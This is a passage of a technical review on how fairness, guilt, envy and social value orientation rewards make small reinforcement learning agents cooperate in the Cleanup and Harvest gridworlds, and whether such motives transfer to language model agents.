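# Do prosocial motives engineered into small reinforcement learning agents carry over to language model agents?

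## Social dilemmas and the two kinds of agents

A social dilemma is a situation where each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A village that shares a fishery faces one, and so does a group whose members must each give up a weekend to repair an irrigation canal. Economists have long studied social dilemmas with human volunteers. AI researchers study them with artificial agents, and at first they mainly used small ones. These small agents are neural networks without language that learn a single game from scratch by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error for a numerical reward.

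Small agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to ruin the shared resource or leave the shared work undone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind changed what the agents learn to value by subtracting a penalty for unequal payoffs from the game's reward (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018). Other teams later added a preferred balance between an agent's own reward and everyone else's, or a response modelled on empathy.

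Language model agents now play the same kinds of game. Each is a pretrained language model that reads a description of the game and answers with an action or a message. A motive that worked in small agents may not have the same effect in these agents, because a small agent's regard for others, if it has any, comes entirely from the reward its designer wrote, whereas a language model already has social habits. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the most basic difference between the two. A designer who gives a language model a dislike of inequality is adding to habits whose strength is unknown.

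Those habits have at least two origins. Pretraining teaches a model to continue human text, and post-training then shapes it with demonstrations and with human or automatic judgements of its answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, before and after post-training, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and matrix games. The model without post-training predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained models predicted better, by about four to one. So models seem to learn the give and take of repeated games from human text, and post-training seems to move them towards the textbook answer.

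Predicting people is a different task from playing, however. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds, using seven model families of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With forty past rounds in context, the pretrained versions contributed to a public good 57 to 60% of the time, and the fully post-trained versions 31 to 42%. This difference is only weak evidence that pretraining favors cooperation, because the pretrained rate hardly changed when the private cost of contributing tripled, which may mean that the payoffs had little influence on these models' choices.

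### Public goods and commons

In a public goods game, players pay a personal cost to provide something all of them share. The linear version gives each of N players an endowment e. Each player puts some amount c into a pool, the game multiplies the pool by a factor α, and everyone receives an equal share whether they paid in or not. With C for the sum of all contributions, a player earns

e − c + αC/N.

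*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the dilemma, which requires the multiplier α to lie between 1 and the number of players, N. Adding one more token to the pool then changes the contributor's own payoff by α/N − 1, which is negative, and the group's total by α − 1, which is positive. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four players start with 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, so a contributed token returns 0.4 to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 80 × 1.6 / 4 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 20 + 60 × 1.6 / 4 = 44.

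The ratio α/N sets how hard the dilemma is, and it varies across experiments. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a game with ten players and a multiplier of 5, so each contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so the return is only 0.23 when all seven share one pool. A difference in contribution rates between these games therefore need not mean that the models differ.

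In a commons game, players draw on a shared resource that collapses if overused. Liu and colleagues use a one-round version for three players. Each takes x units, either 1 or some larger amount h, and earns x(V − X), where X is the total taken and V is a constant. Every unit is therefore worth less the more the group takes. With h = 1.5 and V = 6.3 the payoffs have the same shape as in the public goods game:

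| | All cooperate | All act selfishly | One selfish player among cooperators | The cooperators beside that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (4 players, α = 1.6) | 32 | 20 | 44 | 24 |
| Commons (3 players, h = 1.5) | 3.30 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 2.80 |

The one-round version leaves out the effect of current choices on later rounds. In most of the commons games that agents play, including the simulated fishery GovSim, the amount players leave behind determines how much grows back, so taking too much brings an immediate gain and a later loss. Commons games also differ from public goods games in that they require everybody to hold back rather than somebody to act.

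### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the work on small agents uses two gridworlds, which are simple video games on a board of cells. Hughes and colleagues designed one as a public goods game and the other as a commons game. Five agents move around the board, each seeing only a 15 × 15 window, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used close variants of both games, with episodes of 1,000 steps.

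In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river, and the more waste there is in the river, the more slowly they grow. On each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river, at which point no apples grow. Each episode begins with the river in that state, so no agent gets any reward until one of them cleans. Cleaning gives no reward and works only at close range, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard while others pick the apples.

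In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples remain near it. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two cells, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. A tree in a full patch therefore refills in about 20 steps on average, a tree with one remaining neighbour takes about 200, and a bare patch never refills. An agent alone on the board would have no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode was almost over. When others are present, each agent has an incentive to take that apple before another does, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) points out.

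Both games include a fining beam. When it hits, the user loses 1 point of reward and the target loses 50. A miss has no penalty. A player who punishes another therefore loses reward, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Later versions change this rule. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) version of Clean Up, a beam removes the target from the game for 50 steps instead of fining it. Results from the two versions are hard to compare, since a removed player also stops picking apples and cleaning.

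The rules of Harvest and Cleanup don't show whether the games are social dilemmas, because "cooperating" in them is a whole pattern of movement. Hughes and colleagues therefore tested this by experiment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. They then trained groups with different numbers of cooperators and compared the returns. A game counts as a dilemma if universal cooperation beats both universal defection and being exploited by defectors, and if defecting still pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. Both games met these conditions. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Cleanup has the same incentive structure for human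 players.

Newer software changes some details of the games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* lowers the regrowth chances in Harvest to between a fifth and a half of their original values. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the games so that training runs at least 50 times faster, and keeps those lower chances. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts both games for language models, which receive a text description of the cells around them and must discover some of the rules, such as which pair of tools clears which colour of waste.

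### How a motive gets into an agent

A reinforcement learning agent observes the game, acts and receives a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they led to more total reward than expected, counting later rewards for less. Under own-payoff training, each agent's reward is only what it earns itself. This makes Cleanup hard to learn, because picking an apple brings an immediate reward, while cleaning brings rewards later and mostly to other agents.

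An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds to the game's own reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual form as a weighted sum of the two, where the weight sets how much the motive counts relative to apples collected. The agent learns whatever behaviour raises this sum, and it needs no concept of fairness to do so. Once training stops, the reward affects behaviour only through the habits the network has learned.

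A language model offers three ways in. Prompting puts the motive into words in the text the model reads. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs; researchers often compute this vector from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Neither method changes the model's weights, and Ferrarotti and colleagues stress that whatever a model picks up from its partners during play can vanish with the conversation. Fine-tuning does change the weights, either with examples to imitate or with reinforcement learning, in which case the designer can use the very reward term that shaped the small agents. Three technical names recur in this work:

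- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the agent's behaviour and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic and, as *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) explains, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts from the same starting point.
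- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

### What could carry over

Researchers who say that a motive "transfers" to language models may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A small agent's utility formula is true by construction, because the designer wrote it into the reward, while for a language model such a formula is a hypothesis. Researchers can test whether the model's choices fit an equation for guilt and envy, as they would with a human subject, but a good fit would not show that the model computes anything like that equation.

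Another is the behaviour, meaning the contributions, the clean river and the surviving orchard. Behaviour is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misinterpret. A model that contributes all 20 tokens might dislike inequality, but it might also be reciprocating, repeating what it has read about public goods experiments, or following a hint in the prompt.

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps small agents mainly by giving them an early warning. An agent is penalized as soon as it pulls ahead, long before the resource runs out, so it does not have to learn the link between a greedy act and a distant loss. A prompted language model does not have to learn that link either, at least when it is given the rules, because it can read that an empty patch never regrows. If a prompt about fairness still makes the model more cooperative, the prompt must be working in some other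 way. The early-warning mechanism could fully apply only when reinforcement learning changes the model's weights.

Finally, a language model with the same motive might inherit the small agents' weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", meaning that a selfish partner can gain a good deal at their expense. A language model might also have flaws that no small agent could have, such as sensitivity to the wording of the rules.

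### Five tests of robustness

Producing cooperation among identical agents in one familiar game is an easy test of a prosocial motive. Five harder tests reveal differences between the methods of instilling such a motive.

1. Selfish partners. The experimenter puts a prosocial agent among others that pursue only their own payoff and measures what it loses and what they gain. In a mixed team in OpenSocialJax, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river after two other models had almost stopped. The team did well, but Guo and colleagues found that Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. An agent guided by reciprocity, which withholds cooperation from those who withhold it, should lose less here.

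2. Later own-payoff training. The developer trains the agent further on nothing but its own earnings and checks whether the motive survives. Even training with other aims can shift cooperation. In one model family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of training in following instructions raised it again.

3. A new game. This test means something different for each kind of agent. A small agent trained in Harvest has never had a cleaning action, so researchers usually retrain it in Cleanup with the same reward term, and what they then test is the formula. A language model can read the new rules and play at once, so the same test bears on the motive itself.

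4. Reworded instructions. Only language models face this one. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* makes maximising the player's own score the "sole objective"; the one in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* points out that the group earns more when contributions are high. A robust motive should survive a change of phrasing, though it may reasonably respond to a change in the facts. When Liu and colleagues replaced "this is the last round" with a 99% chance of another, along with a goal of maximising long-run points, restraint in the commons game rose from 44 to 59%, while contributions to the public good stayed at about 73%.

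5. A mixed population. Here the question is what happens to the group, and to the motive, as the share of prosocial agents changes. Claude's restraint in the OpenSocialJax orchard did not last beside four other models. Its notes came to include the line "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast.", and the mixed team stripped the trees far sooner than a team of Claude copies did. The experiment covered only three sampled versions of the game, but it separates two outcomes that an average score would blur: one cooperator could keep a river clean at its own expense, and could not protect an orchard from four others.

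## Inequity aversion in the Cleanup and Harvest gridworlds

A dislike of inequality made small agents cooperate in both gridworlds, but each game needed a different form of it. In Cleanup, groups kept the river clean when their members lost reward for being ahead of the others (guilt). In Harvest, groups spared the trees when at least one member lost reward for being behind (envy) and fined whoever took too much. Hughes and colleagues took the formula for both penalties from a model of human behaviour.

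### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) pooled the results of a dozen laboratory experiments on public goods and found that 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. Yet in an experiment that let players pay to punish one another, roughly 80% contributed everything. Plain generosity can't explain the free-riding, and selfishness can't explain the cooperation under punishment, since a selfish player would never pay to punish. Fehr and Schmidt showed that both results make sense if some people care about how their own payoff compares with everyone else's.

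For N players with payoffs x, they write the utility of player i as

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead, and α is the weight of envy. (It has nothing to do with the pool multiplier in the public goods formula, which happens to use the same letter.) The second sum measures how far player i is ahead, and β is the weight of guilt. Inequality among the others doesn't count.

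Fehr and Schmidt assume that the envy weight α is at least as large as the guilt weight β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. In a two-player game, someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 that person would throw the dollar away to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars. To match the results of bargaining experiments, they assumed that 10% of people have an α of 4 and that the rest are split equally among 1, 0.5 and 0. Later researchers have estimated both weights directly from people's choices, and recently from those of language models. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* pools 85 estimates of envy and guilt from 26 articles and puts the mean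 envy weight at 0.43.

The model predicts when people will stop contributing to a public good. Suppose that each contributed token returns m to every player. Without punishment, any player for whom m + β is below 1 contributes nothing, and if there are more than m(N − 1)/2 such players, nobody else contributes either. With four players and a return of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 free-riders, so a single one is enough to end all contributions. Envy further discourages contributions because it adds to what contributors lose by being behind.

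Once players can punish, one sufficiently envious player can hold everyone else to full contribution, even if all the others are selfish. This enforcer must be willing to contribute when everybody else does, and must give up less than α/((N − 1)(1 + α)) units of its own payoff for each unit it removes from another player, where α is its envy weight. In the gridworlds, a player who fines another loses 1 unit of reward and removes 50 from the target, a ratio of 0.02. With five players, an envy weight of about 0.09 would satisfy the second condition. Harvest is much more complicated than the game in the theorem, but the calculation shows how little reward players give up to punish there.

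### Reward traces

Payoffs in a gridworld arrive at different moments. If agents compared rewards step by step, one that had just picked an apple would look rich for a single step and then level with everyone again. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player a running total that fades over time, called a smoothed reward trace:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here r is the reward from the game, γ is the learning algorithm's discount factor and λ is a number that the designer chooses. If γλ is 0.9, for instance, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent picks it, and about 0.35 of that remains ten steps later. Every agent sees all the traces and learns from a subjective reward that puts them where Fehr and Schmidt had payoffs:

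uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

The guilt term in the 2018 paper has a misplaced index, and the paper's supplement swaps α and β. The version above keeps Fehr and Schmidt's usage, with α for envy and β for guilt.

Suppose one of five agents in Cleanup has been picking apples and has a trace of 10, while the other four have been cleaning and have traces of 2. The free-rider is 8 ahead of everyone, so its guilt penalty is 8β. Each cleaner is 8 behind one agent and level with the other three, so its envy penalty is 8α/4, or 2α. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, the free-rider loses 0.4 on every step and each cleaner loses 10, the value of ten apples.

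Guilt matters more than this comparison suggests, because the penalty recurs. When an agent that is already ahead of everyone picks another apple, its guilt penalty is higher by β on that step and by a shrinking fraction of β on each later step. If the agent stays ahead, and ignoring the discounting of later steps, the extra penalties add up to β/(1 − γλ), where γλ sets how slowly the trace fades. With β = 0.05, the total is half an apple's reward if γλ is 0.9 and a whole apple's if γλ is 0.95. Above 0.95, the penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent does better to leave the apple.

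Envy gives agents a reason to fine others. If one of the cleaners hits the free-rider with the beam, the cleaner's trace falls from 2 to 1 and the free-rider's from 10 to −40, ignoring one step of decay. The cleaner is now only slightly behind the other three cleaners, so its envy penalty drops from 10 to 3.75, which more than makes up for the 1 point of reward it lost by firing. But if the free-rider is envious too, it is now more than 40 points behind everyone and loses about 209 per step until the traces recover, which gives it a strong incentive to fire back.

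### Guilt cleans the river, envy guards the orchard

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), an older algorithm related to PPO in which many copies of each agent play at the same time. Each agent learned separately from its own subjective reward. The experiments varied which penalty the agents had and how many of the five had it. Groups whose agents were trained only on their own payoffs did badly in both games.

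In Cleanup, guilt made a large difference. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's total reward was high. This only worked when guilt was common in the group. Envy didn't increase cooperation in Cleanup.

In Harvest, five guilty agents did only a little better than five selfish ones. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent in five was enough. That agent fined others when they overpicked, and the orchard survived. These groups ate many more apples than selfish groups did, but each fine destroyed 51 points of reward, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" because fines wiped out so much of the gain. They note that people in laboratory experiments also waste resources on punishment.

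The number of inequity-averse agents needed for cooperation matches the Fehr–Schmidt predictions well. In both, a few free-riders spoil cooperation without punishment, but with it a single agent willing to punish them can be enough to sustain cooperation. Only the outcomes match, because Fehr and Schmidt assume players who reason their way to an equilibrium, whereas these agents learn by trial and error.

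Hughes and colleagues also tested the two penalties in three much simpler games, in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents gave apples to a poorer neighbour, even when the apples came from their own supply. Envious agents destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons and did not press them. In these simpler games, each penalty therefore had the effect its name suggests.

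### Why timing matters

A reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a later loss, which is called the credit-assignment problem. An empty orchard at step 800 is very weak evidence that picking a particular apple at step 200 was a mistake. The inequality penalty gives the agent an earlier signal, while the act is still recent.

Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup removed its benefit, and effective policing developed in Harvest only when the envy penalty coincided with the overpicking. This is good evidence that timing matters, because a delay should have mattered much less if the penalties worked simply by making unequal outcomes less attractive overall. It isn't conclusive, though, because a late penalty also discourages the wrong actions, namely whatever the agent is doing when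 the penalty arrives.

Hughes and colleagues point to what agents learn from each penalty, not only its timing, to explain why Cleanup needs guilt and Harvest needs envy. A guilty agent in Cleanup quickly learns by trial and error that it can narrow its lead by cleaning, which makes more apples grow for the others. In Harvest, a guilty agent must learn to hold back, but its guilt rises and falls with the changing arrangement of apples, which is a poor guide to whether it is harvesting sustainably. A fine for overpicking, by contrast, comes at the right time and place. In Cleanup, an agent can learn from a fine to avoid the beam, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

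Their supplement adds a small model of the short-term payoffs. Let a selfish act pay d and a cooperative act pay c, where d is larger, and let x of N agents cooperate. A selfish agent is then ahead of the group average by (d − c)x/N, so guilt reduces its payoff to

d − β(d − c)x/N.

The guilt penalty grows with the number of cooperators, so guilt can sustain cooperation in a group but has little effect when almost everyone is selfish. Agents in Cleanup get no reward until somebody cleans, so there are cooperators early in training. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, which makes guilt less effective early on. Envy works better there because there is always somebody to fine.

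The model is a rough guide at best. Cooperation yields more than selfishness only if βx/N exceeds 1, which requires β to be above 1 because x can't exceed N. The best value in the gridworlds was 0.05. A slowly fading trace could make up the difference by applying the penalty many times, but the supplement doesn't include this calculation. Hughes and colleagues also didn't test the claim about early learning separately, for example by starting Cleanup with a clean river.

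### How exploitable are guilty agents?

Hughes and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. The agents react to past rewards and make no predictions, which is a problem in games with a lot of chance. The designer has to decide how many agents get which penalty, and success depends on the task. They also say that guilty agents are exploitable, citing as evidence that nearly the whole group must be guilty for cooperation to succeed.

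This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A guilty agent that has fallen behind everyone receives no guilt penalty, so from then on it learns from the same reward as a selfish agent. If it is still learning, it may stop cleaning. The group would fail in that case too, even though no agent was exploited for long. Exploitation is a greater danger after training, when an agent that learned to clean among guilty partners is placed with selfish ones and keeps cleaning as it learned to.

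Telling these cases apart requires the earnings of each kind of agent in mixed groups, but Hughes and colleagues published results only for groups as a whole. A reviewer of their paper asked for the separate figures and wondered whether guilt was a bad idea wherever the designer controls only some of the agents. Another reviewer doubted that the method would help beyond a few selected games.

### A retest with newer agents

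Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained the same kind of inequity-averse agent with PPO. They chose its weights using three training runs per game, then trained eight new runs from scratch. There were five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest, and each agent saw the whole map.

In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating apples altogether in every trial run. Mohamed and colleagues think this happened because the trace records only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just eaten therefore seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. The researchers had to use a weak penalty instead.

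Results were worse in Harvest, where the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The group's average total was −1,935 per episode, equivalent to the fines from about 38 hits. This shows that envy can ruin a commons as well as protect it, and that the 2018 success doesn't automatically carry over to another algorithm and a larger group. It doesn't directly contradict the 2018 result, in which a single envious agent could police four others. Here all seven agents had the penalty, and each fine can leave its target further behind and readier to shoot, as in the example above.

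Mohamed and colleagues remedied this in Cleanup by adding to each agent's trace an estimate of the reward it could expect from its current position, so that a cleaner beside a recovering orchard no longer looked poor. Their agents also had to estimate the others' rewards from their own experience, an idea related to empathy. With this addition, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They earned about 270 each, and the poorest agent got more than twice as much as under the original penalty.

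The remedy works only when the agents can see the whole map. When they saw only a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiments, cooperation collapsed. The estimate of each agent's position was then based on a small part of the map, so inequity-averse agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist. Removing the estimate partly restored cooperation.

Choosing the weights is another problem. Researchers usually try many values and keep the best, which doesn't show how much guilt would be reasonable. An α of 5 is more than ten times the human average in the meta-analysis, although weights on traces and weights on final payoffs aren't strictly comparable. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to derive the weight from human data instead. Their data came from 40 volunteers who chose between safe and risky payoffs for themselves and a partner and reported how happy they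 felt. Mehta and Shah calculated a guilt weight of 1.118 from the extra drop in happiness after a bad result for the partner.

Agents with that weight chose the safe option 46% of the time in a similar lottery game, compared with 48% for the volunteers and 10% for agents without guilt. The idea is sensible, but this result could easily be luck. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with far more of it, and each condition had only one training run.

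### Adding altruism to fairness

Inequity aversion does not penalize outcomes in which everyone has nothing. The agents that stopped eating in Cleanup, for example, were perfectly equal. Altruism, in the sense of valuing other agents' rewards directly, can instead allow large inequality in a productive group. In the most productive Cleanup groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained, each agent gained when the others' average reward rose. These groups collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) argues more generally that this kind of altruism can conflict with the fairness that stable cooperation needs.

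Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript they posted online in July 2026, put both motives into one formula. For two agents it is

u = (w · Rₛₑₗf^ρ + (1 − w) · Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

R is an agent's discounted total future reward. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is, much as in social value orientation, and ρ sets how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1, utility is a weighted average of the two rewards. As ρ falls, the smaller reward counts for more, until at minus infinity only the smaller one matters. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent that gets 10 while its partner gets 2 has a utility of about 3.4, compared with 6 if both get 6. If the agent gets 2 and the partner 10, its utility is about 6.5. So these agents are strongly altruistic and slightly prefer this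 last outcome to the equal split.

The formula also differs from the 2018 penalty in using future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues used a trace of past rewards. During training, an agent that cleans gets credit for the apples both agents eat later.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time, running each method ten times. With the combined reward, both agents became regular cleaners in nine runs, compared with two for inequity aversion. Selfish agents never shared the work, and neither did agents that each received the average of both rewards; one cleaned while the other ate. The combined reward also brought in 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion. Inequity-averse pairs cleaned no more than selfish pairs did, and their payoffs were moderately equal mainly because the free-rider left some apples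 for the cleaner.

Wei and colleagues varied altruism and the preference for equality separately to see what each contributes. In Cleanup, less selfish agents cleaned more, but extreme altruism made the work and the rewards very unequal. A stronger preference for equality hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but spread it more evenly between the two agents. In Harvest, altruism had the larger effect, and with enough of it the orchard lasted. The preference for equality had no clear effect there until the researchers set ρ to −10, and even that didn't fully prevent the orchard's decline.

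These results favour the combined reward, but the test was narrow. The main comparisons used only two agents, so a free-rider had just one partner to exploit, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed. Agents with the combined reward also tended not to punish free-riders, which Wei and colleagues count as a limitation. This tendency suggests that such agents would be easy to exploit, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this by pairing them with selfish partners.

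### When agents differ

All these rewards treat a difference in earnings as a sign that an agent has behaved selfishly, which is reasonable when the agents are identical. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the agents differ.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to betray the other. One has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If this suspect betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. An inequity-averse learner would treat the partner as privileged and penalise them for the shorter sentence, even though the partner stayed loyal.

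The same confusion had serious effects in Harvest. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents, five of which received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five only 0.5. In their version, a beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. The low earners were always behind, so they constantly received the envy penalty, and they stopped moving. The high earners then had the orchard to themselves and harvested it sustainably, so this half of the group looked successful when measured by sustainability.

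Unequal rewards don't always cause this much damage. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of their five Cleanup agents, all five ate about the same number of apples, so the favoured two got about twice as much reward as the others.

Demir and colleagues changed the penalty in three ways. First, they rescaled each agent's trace so that its lowest value so far is 0 and its highest is 1, and compared only the rescaled traces. Second, they gave each agent its own multiplier for the social penalties, so that agents whose actions affect the others more can have a stronger motive. Third, they dropped the assumption that every agent can see every other agent's trace. An agent gets current values only from agents in view, which also pass on their latest information about agents further away.

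With these changes, both groups in Harvest kept picking apples and attacked each other less than under the original penalty. The changes also helped in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. When coins were worth different amounts to the two agents, the original penalty produced only partial cooperation, but under the revised penalty both agents learned to take only their own coins. In a Harvest group with unequal abilities, where half the agents had a wider beam, the original penalty made the group more peaceful and productive overall but widened the gap between the two halves. The revised penalty removed that gap.

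The designer still has to choose the multipliers by hand and needs some idea of which agents have more influence. Rescaling also changes which inequalities are penalised. The penalty now applies when one agent is doing better than another relative to their own past earnings. A permanent difference in income no longer triggers it, because an agent that earns a third as much per apple as its neighbour can score just as high on its own scale. The designer may want this for agents with different roles, but it is no longer the aversion to unequal payoffs that Fehr and Schmidt described.

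## Social value orientation in populations of small agents

Guilt and envy both push agents towards equal earnings. Social value orientation (SVO) lets a designer aim for other divisions, including ones where the agent earns less than others. It uses an angle to express how someone wants to divide reward between themselves and others. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° is an even split and 90° is altruistic. Psychologists use the angle to describe people. McKee and colleagues built it into the reward of small agents and trained populations whose members had different angles.

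### The angle in psychology

Psychologists infer a person's angle from choices about money. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, gave people six sliders, each offering a range of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. One slider runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. The angle comes from the average amounts a person chooses:

SVO = arctan((mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)).

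Someone who averages 81 for themselves and 69 for the other person has an angle of arctan(19/31), or about 32°. Murphy and colleagues call people between 22° and 57° prosocial and those between −12° and 22° individualists. People below −12° are competitive and will give up money to keep the other person further behind.

In a study with 56 participants, about 59% were classified as prosocial and 35% as individualists. The angles were stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between two sessions a week apart, but they only weakly predicted behaviour in a social dilemma. Among another 100 people, the angle's correlation with cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma was 0.24.

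A prosocial angle can also come from two different motives. On these sliders, someone who wants equal payoffs will score about 37°, and someone who wants the largest total will score between 37° and 53°. Murphy and colleagues added nine more sliders to tell the two motives apart. The difference matters in a game like Cleanup, where an empty orchard would satisfy an agent that only wants equal payoffs but not one that wants the largest total.

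### From an angle to a reward

McKee and colleagues first calculate how reward is currently divided. An agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward),

where the rewards are fading totals like those Hughes and colleagues used for inequity aversion. The designer gives the agent a target angle, and the agent learns from

U = r − w · |θₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ − θ|.

Here r is the agent's own reward from the game and w is the weight of the social motive.

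Suppose an agent's reward is 4 and the other agents' rewards average 1. Its reward angle is arctan(1/4), or 14°, which is 31° short of a 45° target. The paper gives the targets in degrees but doesn't state the unit for the gap. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty would be about 0.11 if the gap is in radians (0.54) and 6.2 if it is in degrees. A penalty of 6.2 would exceed the agent's whole reward, so the gap is probably in radians.

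The angle depends only on the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' rewards. An agent that earns 4 while the others earn 1 has the same angle as one that earns 40 while the others earn 10. An agent with a 45° target therefore gets no penalty when everyone earns equally little, and its only incentive to increase the harvest is its own share. An agent with a 90° target can meet it by eating nothing, as long as the others get something. It still has some incentive to eat, because its own reward, r, counts in full whatever the target.

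Demir and colleagues point out that negative rewards can also give opposite outcomes the same angle. An agent that receives 2 while the others receive −1 has an angle of −27°, and so does an agent that receives −2 while the others receive 1. Fines of 50 points make negative totals common early in training.

The formula also compares raw earnings, so it has the same problem as inequity aversion when agents differ. In Demir and colleagues' Harvest groups where agents earned different amounts per apple, high and low earners fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. This suggests that the low earners were targeting them to narrow the gap. The difference in time out of the game disappeared when they applied the same changes as for inequity aversion.

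McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

U = r · cos θₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ + r̄ · sin θₜₐᵣ₉ₑₜ,

where r̄ is the others' mean reward. With a 45° target, rewards of 4 and 1 give a utility of about 3.5, and doubling both rewards doubles it. At 90°, the agent's own reward drops out completely.

An angle of 45° means equal concern for oneself and the average of the others. In a group of five, one apple for the agent counts as much as four apples for another agent, and all apples count equally only at arctan 4, or 76°. An angle of 45° is therefore much weaker altruism in a large group than in a pair.

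McKee, Bai and Fiske trained pairs of agents in Coins, where an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. Agents with a 45° target learned to leave each other's coins alone, but agents with a 0° target never did, and their combined score stayed around zero.

The researchers then had 101 people play with four agents: a selfish one, a prosocial one, and a clumsy version of each that replaced half its actions with random ones. People found the prosocial agents warmer and preferred both to either selfish agent. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the regular selfish one, perhaps because the clumsy one took fewer of their coins.

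### Uniform and mixed populations

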